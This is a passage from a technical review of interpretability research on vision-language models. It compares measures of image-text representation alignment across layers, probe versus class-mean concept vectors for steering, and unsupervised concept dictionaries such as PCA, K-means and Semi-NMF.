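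A matching description is also weak evidence of where in the image the model represents the object. In the models that Kravets and colleagues built on Gemma-2-2B, the token that most strongly activated an object's entry lay inside the object's bounding box 93% of the time with the image encoder DINOv2, but only 20% with CLIP. Venhoff and colleagues used CLIP and searched all the visual tokens at once, so their match at layer 18 applies to the image as a whole rather than to individual patches.

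There is separate evidence that early visual tokens fit text features poorly. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) took SAEs from a language model and continued training them on activations from the corresponding VLM. In early layers, SAEs trained to reconstruct visual tokens moved further from their original dictionary than SAEs trained on text tokens alone. The paper's explanation is that the projector's outputs differ from the vectors the language model normally handles.

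### Which side moves

Each layer has its own SAE, trained on that layer's text activations. A match at layer 18 suggests that visual tokens gradually become more like text, but the same curves could arise if visual tokens changed little and text activations came to resemble them.

*Process then Retrieve* (2026) supports this possibility. In that study, visual tokens changed little from layer to layer, while text tokens changed sharply at a few layers. Copying early visual activations into late layers barely changed the model's output distribution. This fits Krojer and colleagues' finding that visual tokens entering the language model already resemble text representations from its middle layers.

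Suharitdamrong, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, found more change in the visual tokens. They trained the vision encoder, projector and language model together, and compared layers using a score that ignores rotation and overall scale. Visual tokens changed smoothly and mostly in later layers, whereas text tokens changed mostly in early ones. Either the different training or the different measure could explain the disagreement with *Process then Retrieve*.

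They also trained models that feed visual features into the language model separately at every layer instead of placing them in the input sequence. In these models the visual representations changed abruptly between layers, because each layer has its own projector and nothing ties one layer's visual features to the next. Such a model may have no single depth at which images and text align, even if its visual features match text well at some layers.

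### Synthesising an image from a word

Wybitul and colleagues took the activation for a word and searched for an image that produces a similar activation at the same layer. If another model recognises the image as the thing the word refers to, the word's activation must have contained some visual information.

To get the text vector, they gave Gemma 3 4B a word such as "Jupiter" as a user's message and averaged the activations over the word's own tokens. They used these positions because in early layers the model has hardly passed information about the word on to later ones. They then subtracted the mean activation over 100 other words, from "gondola" to "knowledge":

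$$\mathrm{rep}_\ell(w)=\mathrm{activation}_\ell(w)-b_\ell^{\text{text}}$$

For the image, they subtracted the mean patch activation of a plain grey picture from each patch p and formed a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{rep}_\ell(I)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,(p_i-b_\ell^{\text{img}}),\qquad \alpha_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{s_i+\log g_i}{\tau}\right)$$

Here s is the cosine similarity between the centred patch and the text vector, and g gives more weight to patches near the middle of the image. The temperature τ determines how strongly the weights concentrate on the best patches.

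Subtracting the two baselines strongly affects the comparison with Venhoff and colleagues. In an idealised case, the activation for the word "dog" is b^text + c and the activation for an image patch of a dog is b^img + c. After centring, both vectors equal c and their cosine similarity is 1. Venhoff and colleagues didn't centre, so a text SAE would receive b^img + c, and would reconstruct it badly if b^img is very different from anything in text. The same two activations would then count as aligned in one study and misaligned in the other. Such an offset is plausible because earlier research found a persistent separation between image and text representations, known as the modality gap.

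The search starts with a grey image and changes it over 600 steps to increase the cosine similarity. Without restrictions, the optimiser could find noise-like patterns that exploit quirks of Gemma. Wybitul and colleagues therefore built each image from components at many resolutions, from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448 pixels, and randomly shifted the image and added noise to it during the optimisation. GPT-5, which played no part in the search, then named the content of each finished image in one word, ten times per image, and GPT-5-mini checked the answers against the concept.

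### What the synthesised images show

The experiment covered over 100 concepts at layers 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 of Gemma's 34 language-model layers. Results depended heavily on whether GPT-5 received a category hint, as in "What animal is in the image?" instead of "What is in the image?". At layer 1, the approximate recognition rates were:

| Category | With hint | Without hint |
|---|---|---|
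| Seasons | 70% | Almost none |
| Animals | Over 50% | 45% |
| Activities | 50% | 15% |
| Celebrations | 30% | Almost none |
| Objects | 25% | 25% |
| Famous people, nationalities, tasks such as translating | Near zero | Near zero |

Wybitul and colleagues argue that lucky guesses can't explain the rates with hints, because most categories have dozens of possible answers. This is fair for animals but not for seasons, where a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The experiment included only four seasons, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points. Animals provide the best evidence, since GPT-5 recognised nearly half of them without hints, but the percentages are based on only ten animals. In the late layers, the reported rate was higher without hints (35–40%) than with them (roughly 15–25%), which is hard to explain except as measurement noise.

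Some images succeeded because they spelled out words describing a concept instead of depicting it. This already happened at layer 1, and it was common among the objects and cities that GPT-5 recognised without a hint. Such an image shows that Gemma links the shapes of letters to a word's text vector, which is different from linking the word to the appearance of a city. Wybitul and colleagues didn't count how many images contained text.

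A failed search shows very little. The search found no recognisable image of Einstein at any layer, but Gemma might still represent his face and his name similarly. The optimiser may have got stuck, or the restrictions on the image may have excluded the right solution. Wybitul and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds. For the same reason, a dip in a layer profile could mean that alignment is weaker at that layer or only that the search is harder there.

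Recognition fell to near zero at layers 15 and 20 in almost every category that had worked at earlier layers. Animals, celebrations and cities partly recovered at layers 25 and 30. When Wybitul and colleagues repeated the animal experiment on another VLM, InternVL 3 8B, the images stayed recognisable through the middle layers. The collapse is therefore not a general feature of VLMs, and even in Gemma it may not be a loss of alignment.

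### Apples, oranges and pooling

A simpler test on real photographs suggests that pooling contributes to the collapse. Wybitul and colleagues compared Gemma's text vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. With mean pooling, each word was more similar to pictures of the right fruit in early and late layers. Between about layers 15 and 22 this no longer held, and both words were more similar to white noise than to either kind of photograph.

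They then kept the same model and photographs but replaced the mean with the maximum, which uses only the patch most similar to the word. The right fruit scored higher at every layer, although the gap narrowed in the middle layers. In InternVL, both kinds of pooling distinguished the fruits at all layers.

Averaging over patches can hide information that individual patches contain. Suppose an image has 256 patches. Every patch shares the same component of length 5 that is unrelated to apples, and ten patches also have a component of length 5 in the apple direction. The best patch then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with "apple". In the mean, the unrelated component keeps its full length while the apple component shrinks to about 0.2, so the similarity is only 0.04. Ordinary differences between backgrounds could easily outweigh that. The maximum over patches is also biased, because even white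 noise has a best patch, so whether matching images score higher than mismatched ones matters more than the maximum's absolute value.

This matters for the synthesis experiment because its pooling also changed with depth. Wybitul and colleagues set the temperature τ to 0.005 at layers 1, 5 and 30, and to 0.5 at layers 10, 15, 20 and 25. If two equally central patches differ by 0.1 in their similarity to the text vector, the better match gets 1.2 times the other's weight at τ = 0.5, and almost 500 million times at τ = 0.005. The method therefore used practically one patch at layer 1 but nearly averaged the central patches at layers 15 and 20, where the fruit test shows that averaging fails.

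Wybitul and colleagues tested whether pooling caused the collapse by repeating the animal experiment with a plain mean. The collapse persisted, which they took as a sign that it reflects how Gemma processes images and text rather than their method. But the plain mean differs little from the pooling they had already used at layers 15 and 20. It did lower recognition at layer 1, from over 50% to 35%. A better test would use the low temperature in the middle layers. Pooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, since layers 10 and 25 had the same high temperature and still produced some recognisable images.

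### Comparing whole spaces

Instead of testing concepts one at a time, researchers can ask whether two sets of activations arrange the same inputs in the same way. A widely used score for this is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a set of images and their captions, one computes the inner products between all pairs of image vectors, and separately those between all pairs of caption vectors. After centring, this gives two matrices, A and B, and CKA is the cosine similarity between them:

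$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

Nearest-neighbour overlap is a less strict measure of alignment. It lists the k inputs closest to each image and the k closest to its caption, then averages the share that the two lists have in common across all image-caption pairs.

Both scores use only relations within each space, so they can compare networks with different numbers of dimensions. They also stay the same if one space is rotated. Image and text activations could therefore have a CKA of 1 even if the vectors for a pictured dog and the word "dog" were at right angles. A later layer might then be unable to read both with the same weights.

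Alignment scores are central to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even between vision and language. Researchers often compute a score for every pair of layers from two models and report the highest. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that reporting the highest score inflates the result in two ways.

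Unrelated activations already have a positive score at a single pair of layers. For nearest-neighbour overlap the expected value is k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs. For CKA it grows roughly with the number of dimensions divided by the number of inputs, so wider models look more similar by chance. Choosing the best pair of layers then adds to this. If M is the number of pairs, μ the average chance score and σ the scale of its random variation, the expected maximum satisfies

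$$\mathbb{E}[T_{\max}]\le \mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

for some constant C. Two networks with 32 layers each offer 1,024 pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues confirmed the effect with random numbers in place of activations. The best CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128, even though there was nothing to find.

Their correction repeats the whole procedure on shuffled data. They assign each image the wrong caption, apply the same shuffle at every layer, recompute all the scores and take the maximum again. After many shuffles, they have a threshold c that chance exceeds only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

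$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\!\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

Correcting each pair of layers separately and then choosing the best isn't enough, because the choice inflates the score again.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that more capable models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but found little evidence that the overall geometry converges.

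Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the calibration can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA is higher in layers where activations spread over more directions. When the calibration takes the maximum over shuffled data, it sets the threshold near the highest chance level of any pair of layers, even if the best real score came from a different pair. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the score does, calibration can reverse the trend.

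This happened in the LLaMA-1 family, where the correlation between CKA and model size went from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the score grew faster than the threshold, the correlation barely changed (0.93 to 0.89). When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at mid-depth or at the end, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend in all four families they tested. Calibration also had almost no effect on a version of CKA with a chance level of zero at every layer. So the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe is real, but their conclusion about global geometry depends on searching over layers.

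Even at a fixed layer, the result can depend on preprocessing. In the BLOOMZ family at mid-depth, the trends for CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap were 0.70 and 0.84 with the original preprocessing. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping of extreme values and only rescaled the vectors to unit length, the trends reversed to −1.00 and −0.92. Several of these trends also come from few models. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

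Measured alignment also depends on the size of the test set. When Shi and colleagues increased the set from 256 to 16,384 images, the median overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, so the measured overlap rose from about 2.3 times chance to about 14 times. Agreement is also harder with more images, because each image's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it.

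Both of these studies compare separately trained models, not the layers of one VLM. In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a whole-space score within two VLMs. They computed the Gromov–Wasserstein distance between mean-pooled image features from each vision-encoder layer and the model's representations of the corresponding questions. This measure compares the pairwise distances within one space to those within the other. After the projector, the score varied little across layers, and they recommend it for diagnosing alignment rather than for choosing a layer. The score allows any matching between images and questions, so a low distance doesn't show that each image corresponds to its own question.

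### Which definitions are compatible

The measures in this dispute differ in how much can change between image and text activations before they register a mismatch:

| Measure | Differences it ignores | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a text SAE | None by design | Match around layer 18 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, at no layer in LLaMA-3.1-8B |
| Cosine similarity after centring | A constant offset, and the length of each vector | Match from layer 1 for some concepts in Gemma 3 4B |
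| CKA | A constant offset, rotation and overall scale | Growth with model size disputed |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Also any change to distances that preserves their order | Growth with model capability survives calibration |

If the image and text vectors for every input were identical, all four measures would show a match. Adding a constant offset between them would remove the match in the SAE result but not in the other three. Rotating one space would then remove the match in cosine similarity but not in CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap. Stretching large distances more than small ones could lower CKA without changing any input's nearest neighbours.

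Visual tokens can therefore be aligned with text in Wybitul and colleagues' sense but not yet in Venhoff and colleagues' sense, even at the same layer of the same model. Their vectors can be unlike text vectors overall and still differ from one another in the directions that distinguish the corresponding words. Image and text representations can also share neighbourhoods despite low CKA, or have high CKA without sharing any directions. The early-layer results do rule out the broader claim that visual tokens have no meaningful relation to text until the middle of the network, at least for animals in Gemma 3.

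GPT-4o's judgements are harder to reconcile with early alignment. If early visual tokens already point in the right directions, the most active text features should describe the image more often than Venhoff and colleagues found. The offset could be activating irrelevant features so strongly that the relevant ones are not among the most active. The models could also differ in how early they align, since Gemma 3's language model was trained on images, while Venhoff and colleagues kept theirs frozen. One could test these explanations by replacing the mean of the visual tokens with the mean of text activations before applying the SAE. If the features' descriptions then matched the image from the first layers on, the offset would explain most of the disagreement.

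## Concept vectors from labelled examples

A class-mean vector and the weight vector of a linear probe can be nearly orthogonal, even when they come from the same images, labels and layer. One may then steer the model while the other has little effect.

### Two vectors from one set of labels

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, write the class-mean vector for layer l as

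$$v_l=\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{p\in D_p} r_l(p)-\frac{1}{|D_n|}\sum_{p'\in D_n} r_l(p')$$

Here r is the residual stream at a chosen token position, D_p is the set of inputs with the concept, and D_n is the set without it. If there is no sensible negative set, Su and colleagues drop the second term, so the vector also includes whatever all the inputs have in common.

A linear probe computes the score w·h + b for an activation h, and training looks for the weights w that best separate the two classes. In one idealised case, these weights have a simple formula. Suppose the activations in each class follow a normal distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance matrix S, which describes how activations vary within a class. If d = μ₁ − μ₀, the log-ratio of the two densities is

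$$\log\frac{p_1(h)}{p_0(h)}=-\tfrac12(h-\mu_1)^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu_1)+\tfrac12(h-\mu_0)^\top S^{-1}(h-\mu_0)=(S^{-1}d)^\top h+\text{const}$$

The quadratic terms in the log-likelihood ratio cancel because both classes share the covariance S. No classifier can do better than comparing this ratio with a threshold, so the best probe points along S⁻¹d, where d is the difference between the class means. The class-mean vector is d. The two directions are the same only if multiplying d by S leaves its direction unchanged, for example when activations vary equally in all directions.

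Here is a case with two dimensions:

$$d=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.18\\0.18&0.04\end{pmatrix},\qquad S^{-1}d\propto\begin{pmatrix}0.04\\-0.18\end{pmatrix}$$

$$\cos(d,S^{-1}d)=\frac{0.04}{\sqrt{0.04^2+0.18^2}}\approx 0.217$$

The angle between the probe's vector and the class-mean vector is about 77 degrees. The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, so it can't separate them by itself, but the probe gives it 4.5 times as much weight as the first, with the opposite sign, because the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 within each class. For example, if the first coordinate mixes "dog" with the brightness of the picture and the second contains only brightness, the probe can use the second to estimate how much of the first is due to brightness and subtract it. If both classes are equally common, the probe's accuracy is 87%, compared with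 69% along the class-mean vector.

The same probe would be a poor steering vector. Adding enough of it to move the first coordinate by 1, the distance between the class means, would also move the second by −4.5, more than 22 times that coordinate's standard deviation. Ordinary pictures would almost never produce such an activation. The class-mean vector makes the same change to the first coordinate without changing the second.

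Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and with fewer examples than dimensions S has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore study a family of vectors with a regularisation strength λ:

$$w_\lambda\propto(S+\lambda I)^{-1}d$$

As λ grows, the vector turns towards the class-mean vector. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 0.1 reduces the angle between them from 77 to 52 degrees, and λ = 0.52, the average variance per coordinate, reduces it to 18 degrees. Two researchers who both report using a linear probe can therefore get quite different concept vectors if they regularise differently.

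### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish between filters and patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In one of their examples, the first of two channels has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has almost none. The best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the label. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

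They also show how to turn a filter into a pattern. For a single concept, one multiplies the filter by Σ, the covariance matrix of all activations from both classes together. If a share π of the examples contains the concept, then Σ = S + π(1 − π)dd^⊤, and applying it to the ideal probe gives

$$\Sigma S^{-1}d=\big(1+\pi(1-\pi)\,d^\top S^{-1}d\big)\,d$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the result points along d. In the example with equally common classes, the calculation turns (0.04, −0.18) into (0.0176, 0). The ideal probe is therefore the concept's filter, and the class-mean vector is its pattern.

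Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the distinction to concept vectors in image classifiers. They created pairs of images with and without a concept, for instance by adding a timestamp to photographs of skin or by brightening X-rays of hands. They took the difference between the two activations in a pair as the true concept direction. Across three datasets and all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, class-mean vectors were closer to this direction than the weights of a support vector machine (SVM), a common linear classifier, though the SVM weights separated the classes better. The test somewhat favours class-mean vectors, since its reference is also a difference between activations with and without the concept. But the reference is reasonable because it captures how adding the concept to an image changes the activations.

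Pahde and colleagues also used concept vectors to make networks ignore the timestamp. To measure success, they estimated the share of the evidence for a prediction that came from the part of the image with the timestamp. In VGG16, this share fell from 62% to 26% with the class-mean vector, but only to 54–60% with the weights of four kinds of linear model. In ResNet18, no vector made much difference, and the share fell from 30% to 28–29%.

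If the dog pictures contain more grass than the other pictures, the class-mean vector d includes grass no matter how many pictures the researcher collects. Converting a filter into a pattern doesn't remove the grass, because the conversion returns the same d. A probe can learn to give grass little weight if the training data include some dogs indoors and some lawns without dogs. Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for tasks that depend on detecting a concept, and class-mean vectors for tasks that need its direction.

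### Good detectors and good steering vectors

Studies of real models show the same trade-off. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes two classes of text-model activations that overlap considerably along the line between their means, although a linear classifier separates them fairly well. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) compared trained probes in VLMs with a classifier that assigns visual tokens to the nearest class mean. With 16 labelled examples, the trained probes more often chose the correct answer from four colours (55.0% against 49.4%), four shapes (51.9% against 39.9%) and four activities (80.3% against 70.3%).

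De Senneville and colleagues also propose vectors based on how the model answers a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour. They measure how small changes to the visual tokens would change the score of each possible answer. With 16 images, these vectors identified 72.5% of the colours, more than vectors that average activations or separate classes. For the names of objects, they identified 78.7%, compared with 86.8% for trained probes.

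Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the vector that best detects a concept is also the one that steers best. They used three text models and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, and computed every vector in the family from the same activations. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they compared vectors at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed the models' next-word predictions on unrelated sentences. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the vectors that steered best were at least as close to the class-mean vector as those that detected best.

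The class-mean vector wasn't always the best steering vector. For sentiment, a vector between the two ends had a 27–56% stronger effect at the main layer. This advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for detection and steering.

Some researchers already use a different vector for each purpose. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of VLMs, uses probes to locate information and class-mean vectors to steer the model, because probes can pick up features that have no effect on the output.

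### Three extraction methods in three VLMs

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, compared probes and class-mean vectors as steering vectors in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They took activations from the projector's output, before any language-model layer, where an image consists of 256 visual tokens.

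An object may cover only a few of these tokens, so the probe has to learn which ones matter. For a concept c it learns a vector u_c, gives every token a weight α, and predicts whether the image contains the concept:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp(h_t^\top u_c)}{\sum_\tau \exp(h_\tau^\top u_c)},\qquad \hat y=\sigma\Big(w_{\text{out}}\sum_t\alpha_t\,h_t^\top u_c+b_{\text{out}}\Big)$$

The function σ turns the score into a probability. Savietto and colleagues rescaled u_c to length 1 and used it as the concept vector because it determines both the token weights and the score.

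For the class-mean vector, they averaged the relevant tokens from images with the concept and subtracted the mean of all activations:

$$\hat v_c=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_{\text{glob}}}{\lVert\mu_c-\mu_{\text{glob}}\rVert}$$

Their third method modifies the probes with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Consider the 36 combinations of six colours and six shapes. If the vector for "red square" is the sum of a part for red and a part for square, and likewise for the others, the 36 vectors can vary in only ten independent ways, five for colour and five for shape. Savietto and colleagues kept the ten main directions V and projected each probe onto them:

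$$v_{\text{PCA}}=VV^\top \hat v_{\text{probe}}$$

To steer from concept A to concept B, they changed every visual token h:

$$h'=h-(h^\top\hat v_A)\,\hat v_A+(h^\top\hat v_A)\,\hat v_B$$

This replaces the token's component along A with one of the same size along B. Tokens with only a small component along A barely change, and there is no steering strength to tune.

This test has no strength setting, which may put probes at a disadvantage. In the two-dimensional example, removing the class-mean direction from the activation (1, 0) leaves nothing. Removing the probe direction leaves (0.95, 0.21), so 95% of the concept's contribution remains. A probe could therefore fail because the intervention is too weak, even if a stronger intervention along the same vector would work. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by comparing vectors when their side effects were equal.

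### Steering colours in photographs

The first test used vectors for six colours, extracted from synthetic images with one shade per colour. Savietto and colleagues applied them to 60 real photographs, ten per colour. For each photograph, they steered the model towards each of the other five colours and asked it to name the object's colour in one word. An attempt succeeded if the model named the target colour, and more specific answers such as "lime" counted as failures.

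| Extraction method | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 3.7% | 61.1% | 3.7% |
| PCA-regularised probe | 32.2% | 92.0% | 16.3% |
| Class-mean vector | 84.7% | 88.4% | 95.7% |

The attention probes detected the colours in new synthetic images with at least 99.6% accuracy in all three models. Yet they almost never changed the answers of Qwen and Gemma, so even near-perfect detection doesn't establish that a vector will steer a model. On InternVL, however, the same kind of probe succeeded in most attempts, and the PCA-regularised probe did slightly better than the class-mean vector. The difference was about 11 of 300 attempts, several of which shared a photograph, and could easily be chance.

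### Steering combinations of colour and shape

The second test used synthetic images with several objects and a stricter criterion. After steering from a red square to a blue triangle, for example, the model had to report the blue triangle, stop reporting the red square, and still report an unrelated third object. Savietto and colleagues included only cases in which the model, without steering, answered correctly for both the original image and one that actually contained the new object.

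In an appendix, they repeated this test with a simpler probe that averages all 256 tokens before classifying. The table includes both versions.

| Extraction method | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| PCA-regularised attention probe | 44.2% | 46.8% | 17.9% |
| Mean-pooled probe | 53.5% | 2.9% | 10.4% |
| PCA-regularised mean-pooled probe | 37.8% | 3.0% | 20.8% |
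| Class-mean vector | 78.1% | 35.9% | 75.3% |

Class-mean vectors did best on Qwen and Gemma, but on InternVL the PCA-regularised attention probe beat them by 11 percentage points. The test had up to 648 trials per model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In a preliminary test on photographs of objects with a recognisable shape, class-mean vectors changed the shape InternVL reported in 1.1% of attempts, compared with 22% for the PCA-regularised probe. Class-mean vectors again did best on Qwen and Gemma, at 19.7% and 25.8%. Savietto and colleagues take the success of class means as a sign that models combine colour and shape additively, but the InternVL results make this doubtful as a general conclusion.

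The averages in the shape test also depend heavily on which shapes the photographs contained. Steering Qwen with class-mean vectors worked in 86% of attempts to steer it away from a star, but in only 1% of attempts to steer it away from a square. Squares made up 126 of the 297 questions in the initial set, so a set with more stars would have produced a much higher average.

A worse detector can be a better steering vector. The attention probes classified 98–99.9% of new images correctly, compared with 73–89% for the mean-pooled probes, but the mean-pooled probes raised steering success on Qwen from zero to 53.5%. In these experiments, whether a probe can steer depends on how it pools its tokens.

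PCA had no consistent effect either. It helped the attention probes in all three models, but for mean-pooled probes it doubled the success rate on Gemma and lowered it on Qwen.

The covariance argument probably explains only part of the attention probes' failure. If the class-mean vectors of all 36 combinations lie in a ten-dimensional space, as the PCA method assumes, then the ideal linear probes also fit into ten dimensions, because each is a class-mean vector multiplied by the same matrix, Σ⁻¹, up to scale. Projecting these probes onto ten principal components would leave them unchanged, but projecting the trained probes raised success on Qwen from 0 to 44.2%. This suggests that the trained probes also contained components specific to each probe, such as noise from training.

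### Method and data changed together

Savietto and colleagues trained the probes and computed the class means on different images. They trained the probes on crowded scenes, in which a target appeared among 2 to 40 other objects, many of them with the same colour or shape. Each probe for a combination had about 1,100 such images. They computed the class means from images of a single shape on a white background, with 81 positions for each combination. Because both the images and the algorithm differed, we can't tell from these numbers how much of the difference between 3.7% and 84.7% on Qwen is due to the algorithm.

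The results could depend heavily on the images. In crowded scenes, much of the variation within a class comes from the other objects, and an ideal probe's direction differs from the class-mean direction to cancel that variation. Class means computed from these scenes might steer less well, and probes trained on isolated shapes might steer better. The two methods also used different information about location. The probes were trained with only a label for the whole image, so they had to learn to locate the object, whereas the class means were computed from tokens that the researchers had selected as relevant.

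Comparisons between the probes don't have this problem, because the attention probes and mean-pooled probes were trained on the same images with the same procedure. On Qwen, changing only the pooling, from attention to mean, raised success from none of the trials to over half. So the extraction method clearly matters, even though the advantage of class means over probes in VLMs remains uncertain. Sadeghi and Becker used matched data and so provide better evidence for that advantage, but only in text models.

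The experiments also can't show whether the ranking of methods changes with depth, because Savietto and colleagues extracted and applied all their vectors at the projector's output. They name the restriction to the vision output as a limitation. The covariance of activations can differ between layers, which can change the angle between a probe and a class-mean vector. A probe that fails at the language model's input might work at layer 15, or the reverse, and finding out would require steering at successive depths.

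### A geometry that every method recovers

The steering results changed with the extraction method, but the relations between the concept vectors did not. Savietto and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between all pairs of the 36 colour-shape vectors. Pairs with the same colour or the same shape were more similar than pairs that shared neither. In Gemma, the two groups' similarity values didn't overlap. This compositional structure appeared in all three models with every extraction method.

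The different image sets make it hard to explain a difference between methods, but agreement across them shows that the structure doesn't depend on one particular set of images. The PCA-regularised probes add little to this evidence because, unlike the attention probes and the class-mean vectors, they are built on the assumption that colour and shape combine in this way.

The covariance formula helps explain how the structure can survive when steering does not. Suppose the class-mean vector for a combination is a colour part a plus a shape part b. An ideal probe then points along

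$$\Sigma^{-1}(a+b)=\Sigma^{-1}a+\Sigma^{-1}b$$

Each probe vector is again a colour part plus a shape part, so two probes for red objects still share a component, although the exact similarities between probes can change. Each probe may still point far away from its class-mean vector. Steering depends on where each vector points in the model's activation space, which the relations between the vectors don't determine. For example, the attention probes for colour-shape pairs had the compositional structure but almost never steered any of the three models.

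Savietto and colleagues also found that this geometry is related to the models' mistakes. They asked the models whether an object, such as a purple heart, was present among up to 40 others, and measured the similarity between that object's class-mean vector and the closest vector of another object. Accuracy fell as this similarity rose, with correlations between −0.90 and −0.97 when the object was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent. These correlations use accuracy averaged over groups of trials, which usually makes them stronger than correlations across individual trials.

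Savietto and colleagues used only class-mean vectors for this analysis. Other extraction methods would probably give a similar result, since the similarity depends mostly on whether two objects share a colour or shape, and all the methods recover that. But the correlation could also arise without any interference between vectors, because a purple star is easier to mistake for a purple heart than a green square is.

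In a second task, the models chose which of several colours was closest to a given one. Savietto and colleagues extracted class-mean vectors for 100 hues and tested whether similarity between the vectors predicted the models' answers better than distance on the colour wheel. The two measures predicted the chosen colour about equally well, with 70–75% accuracy for vector similarity and 67–72% for colour-wheel distance. Vector similarity was better at predicting the models' confidence, with correlations of 0.78–0.84 compared with 0.60–0.66. The class-mean vectors therefore contain some information about the models' behaviour that colour-wheel distance doesn't, but these correlations don't show that the models use the vectors to compare colours.

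## Concept dictionaries learned without labels

A probe or a class-mean vector can only represent a concept that someone chose to label. Dictionary methods need no labels, so they can find concepts that nobody was looking for. But each dictionary method restricts the form a concept can take.

### One factorisation, different constraints

If the columns of a matrix Z are M activations, a dictionary method approximates Z as a product of two matrices:

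$$Z\approx UV$$

Each of the K columns of U is a concept vector. Each column of V lists how much of every concept vector goes into one activation. Reconstruction alone can't determine U, because for any invertible matrix A,

$$UV=(UA)(A^{-1}V)$$

The dictionary UA therefore reconstructs the activations exactly as well as U does, using different concept vectors. Each method settles on a solution by constraining U, V or both:

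| Method | Constraint on the dictionary U | Constraint on the weights V | What a concept looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | None | One entry per activation, with weight 1 | A typical example |
| PCA | Entries at right angles, with length 1 | None, so weights can be negative | An axis with two opposite ends |
| Semi-NMF | Entries no longer than 1 | No negative weights, and preferably few active ones | A part that adds to other parts |
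| SAE | Usually limited length | No negative weights, few active ones, computed by a small network | A part from a much larger inventory |

Different dictionaries can fit the same activations. Suppose the activations come from pictures of black puppies, white puppies, black adult dogs and white adult dogs. With four entries, K-means can give each kind of dog its own entry. PCA can use one axis from black to white and another from puppy to adult. Semi-NMF and SAEs can't use negative weights, so they would need separate entries for "black" and "white", and could describe a black puppy as "black" plus "puppy".

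PCA gives the lowest possible squared reconstruction error for a given number of dictionary entries, once the mean has been subtracted. It would be the obvious choice if accurate reconstruction were enough to find meaningful concepts.

### Twenty concepts for one word

Parekh and colleagues compared K-means, PCA and Semi-NMF on a captioning model in 2024, in an early application of dictionary learning to generative VLMs. They built a separate dictionary for each word. For "dog", they used 3,693 activations from layer 31 of the language model. Their version of Semi-NMF minimises

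$$\lVert Z-UV\rVert_F^2+\lambda\lVert V\rVert_1\quad\text{with } V\ge 0,\ \lVert u_k\rVert\le 1$$

The second term sums all the weights, which favors using few entries at a time. The researchers chose 20 entries because this was about the smallest number that halved the reconstruction error. The entries for "dog" included hot dogs, black dogs, long-haired dogs, running dogs, and dogs together with cats.

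They named each entry by applying LogitLens to its concept vector. For each new image, they took the most active entry and used CLIPScore, a rescaled cosine similarity between CLIP's image and text embeddings, to measure how well the entry's words matched the image. They also measured the average share of an entry's words that it had in common with another entry. Besides the three methods, they tested a simple dictionary made of the longest activation vectors.

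| Source of the words | CLIPScore, "dog" | CLIPScore, 30 other nouns | Shared words, "dog" | Shared words, 30 other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.519 | 0.516 | – | – |
| Longest activations | 0.546 | 0.626 | 37% | 44% |
| PCA | 0.559 | 0.547 | 0.4% | 5% |
| K-means | 0.599 | 0.637 | 50% | 45% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.610 | 0.631 | 9% | 16% |
| Human captions | 0.783 | 0.763 | – | – |

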